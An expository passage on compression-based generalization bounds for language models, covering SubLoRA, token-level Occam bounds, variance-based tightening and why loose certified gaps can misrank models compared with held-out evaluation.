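Code lengths have been more useful for proving guarantees about language models than for training them. The Occam bound applies to any network with a codeword, but with the 16-bit code it is vacuous, meaning it guarantees a loss no better than random guessing. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), by Lotfi and colleagues, gave the first non-vacuous bounds for these models by training ones that are easy to compress.

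*Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes SubLoRA, a method that combines LoRA with subspace training. LoRA keeps each large weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices. Subspace training lets the adjustable numbers move only along a limited set of random directions. The sender and receiver can generate the starting weights and the directions from a shared random seed, so the message only has to contain the position along each direction, rounded to one of a few possible values.

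Log-loss has no maximum, and bounds of this kind need one. Mixing the model's predictions with a small share of the uniform distribution provides it. If the loss per token can then range over B bits, the Occam bound becomes

expected loss ≤ training loss + B · √[(L(h) · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)]

Suppose that L(h) is a million bits and B is 20. With 10 million documents as the independent examples, the added term is 3.7 bits per token, which makes the bound nearly useless. If each document has 1,000 tokens and every token counts as an example, the term falls to 0.12 bits. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counts tokens this way. Because tokens in a text depend on each other, the proof uses an inequality for dependent sequences. The resulting bound covers the expected loss if each next token were redrawn given its context in the training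 text, which is a weaker guarantee than low loss on new documents.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the bound by replacing the worst-case range of the loss with its measured variance. They considered models whose training data grow in proportion to their size. A common ratio is 20 tokens per weight, so a code with 4 bits per weight takes 0.2 bits per token at every model size. The bound still improves with scale, because the loss varies less in larger models and rounding their weights raises the loss less.

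*Requential Coding* (2026) gives the newest bounds, compressing models with the help of self-generated training data. For models trained on 2 billion tokens of web text, the guaranteed loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per token as the size grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. Bounds based on rounding an ordinary trained model diverged. When the amount of text is fixed, a code with a fixed number of bits per weight gets longer in proportion to the model, and at 4 bits per weight the largest of these models takes half a bit per token. When the data grew with the model, the certified gap was 0.26 nats at 247 million weights.

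A gap of 0.26 nats is small for a guarantee but large for choosing between models. The full recipe of Baron and colleagues, including ensembles, gained about 0.15 nats over earlier recipes, and the masking penalty that Xu and colleagues added to tuned weight decay gained 0.03. A bound this loose can easily rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose one model has a training loss of 4.0 and an added term of 0.1, while another has a training loss of 3.4 and an added term of 1.0. The first has the lower bound, 4.1 against 4.4, but the second may well predict better.

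Making a model compressible can also make it worse. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* acknowledges that the models with useful document-level bounds generated low-quality text, and that it is unclear what their bounds imply for better models. Testing on held-out text avoids both problems, because it evaluates the model that people will actually use and gives a guarantee that does not depend on how many weights the model has.
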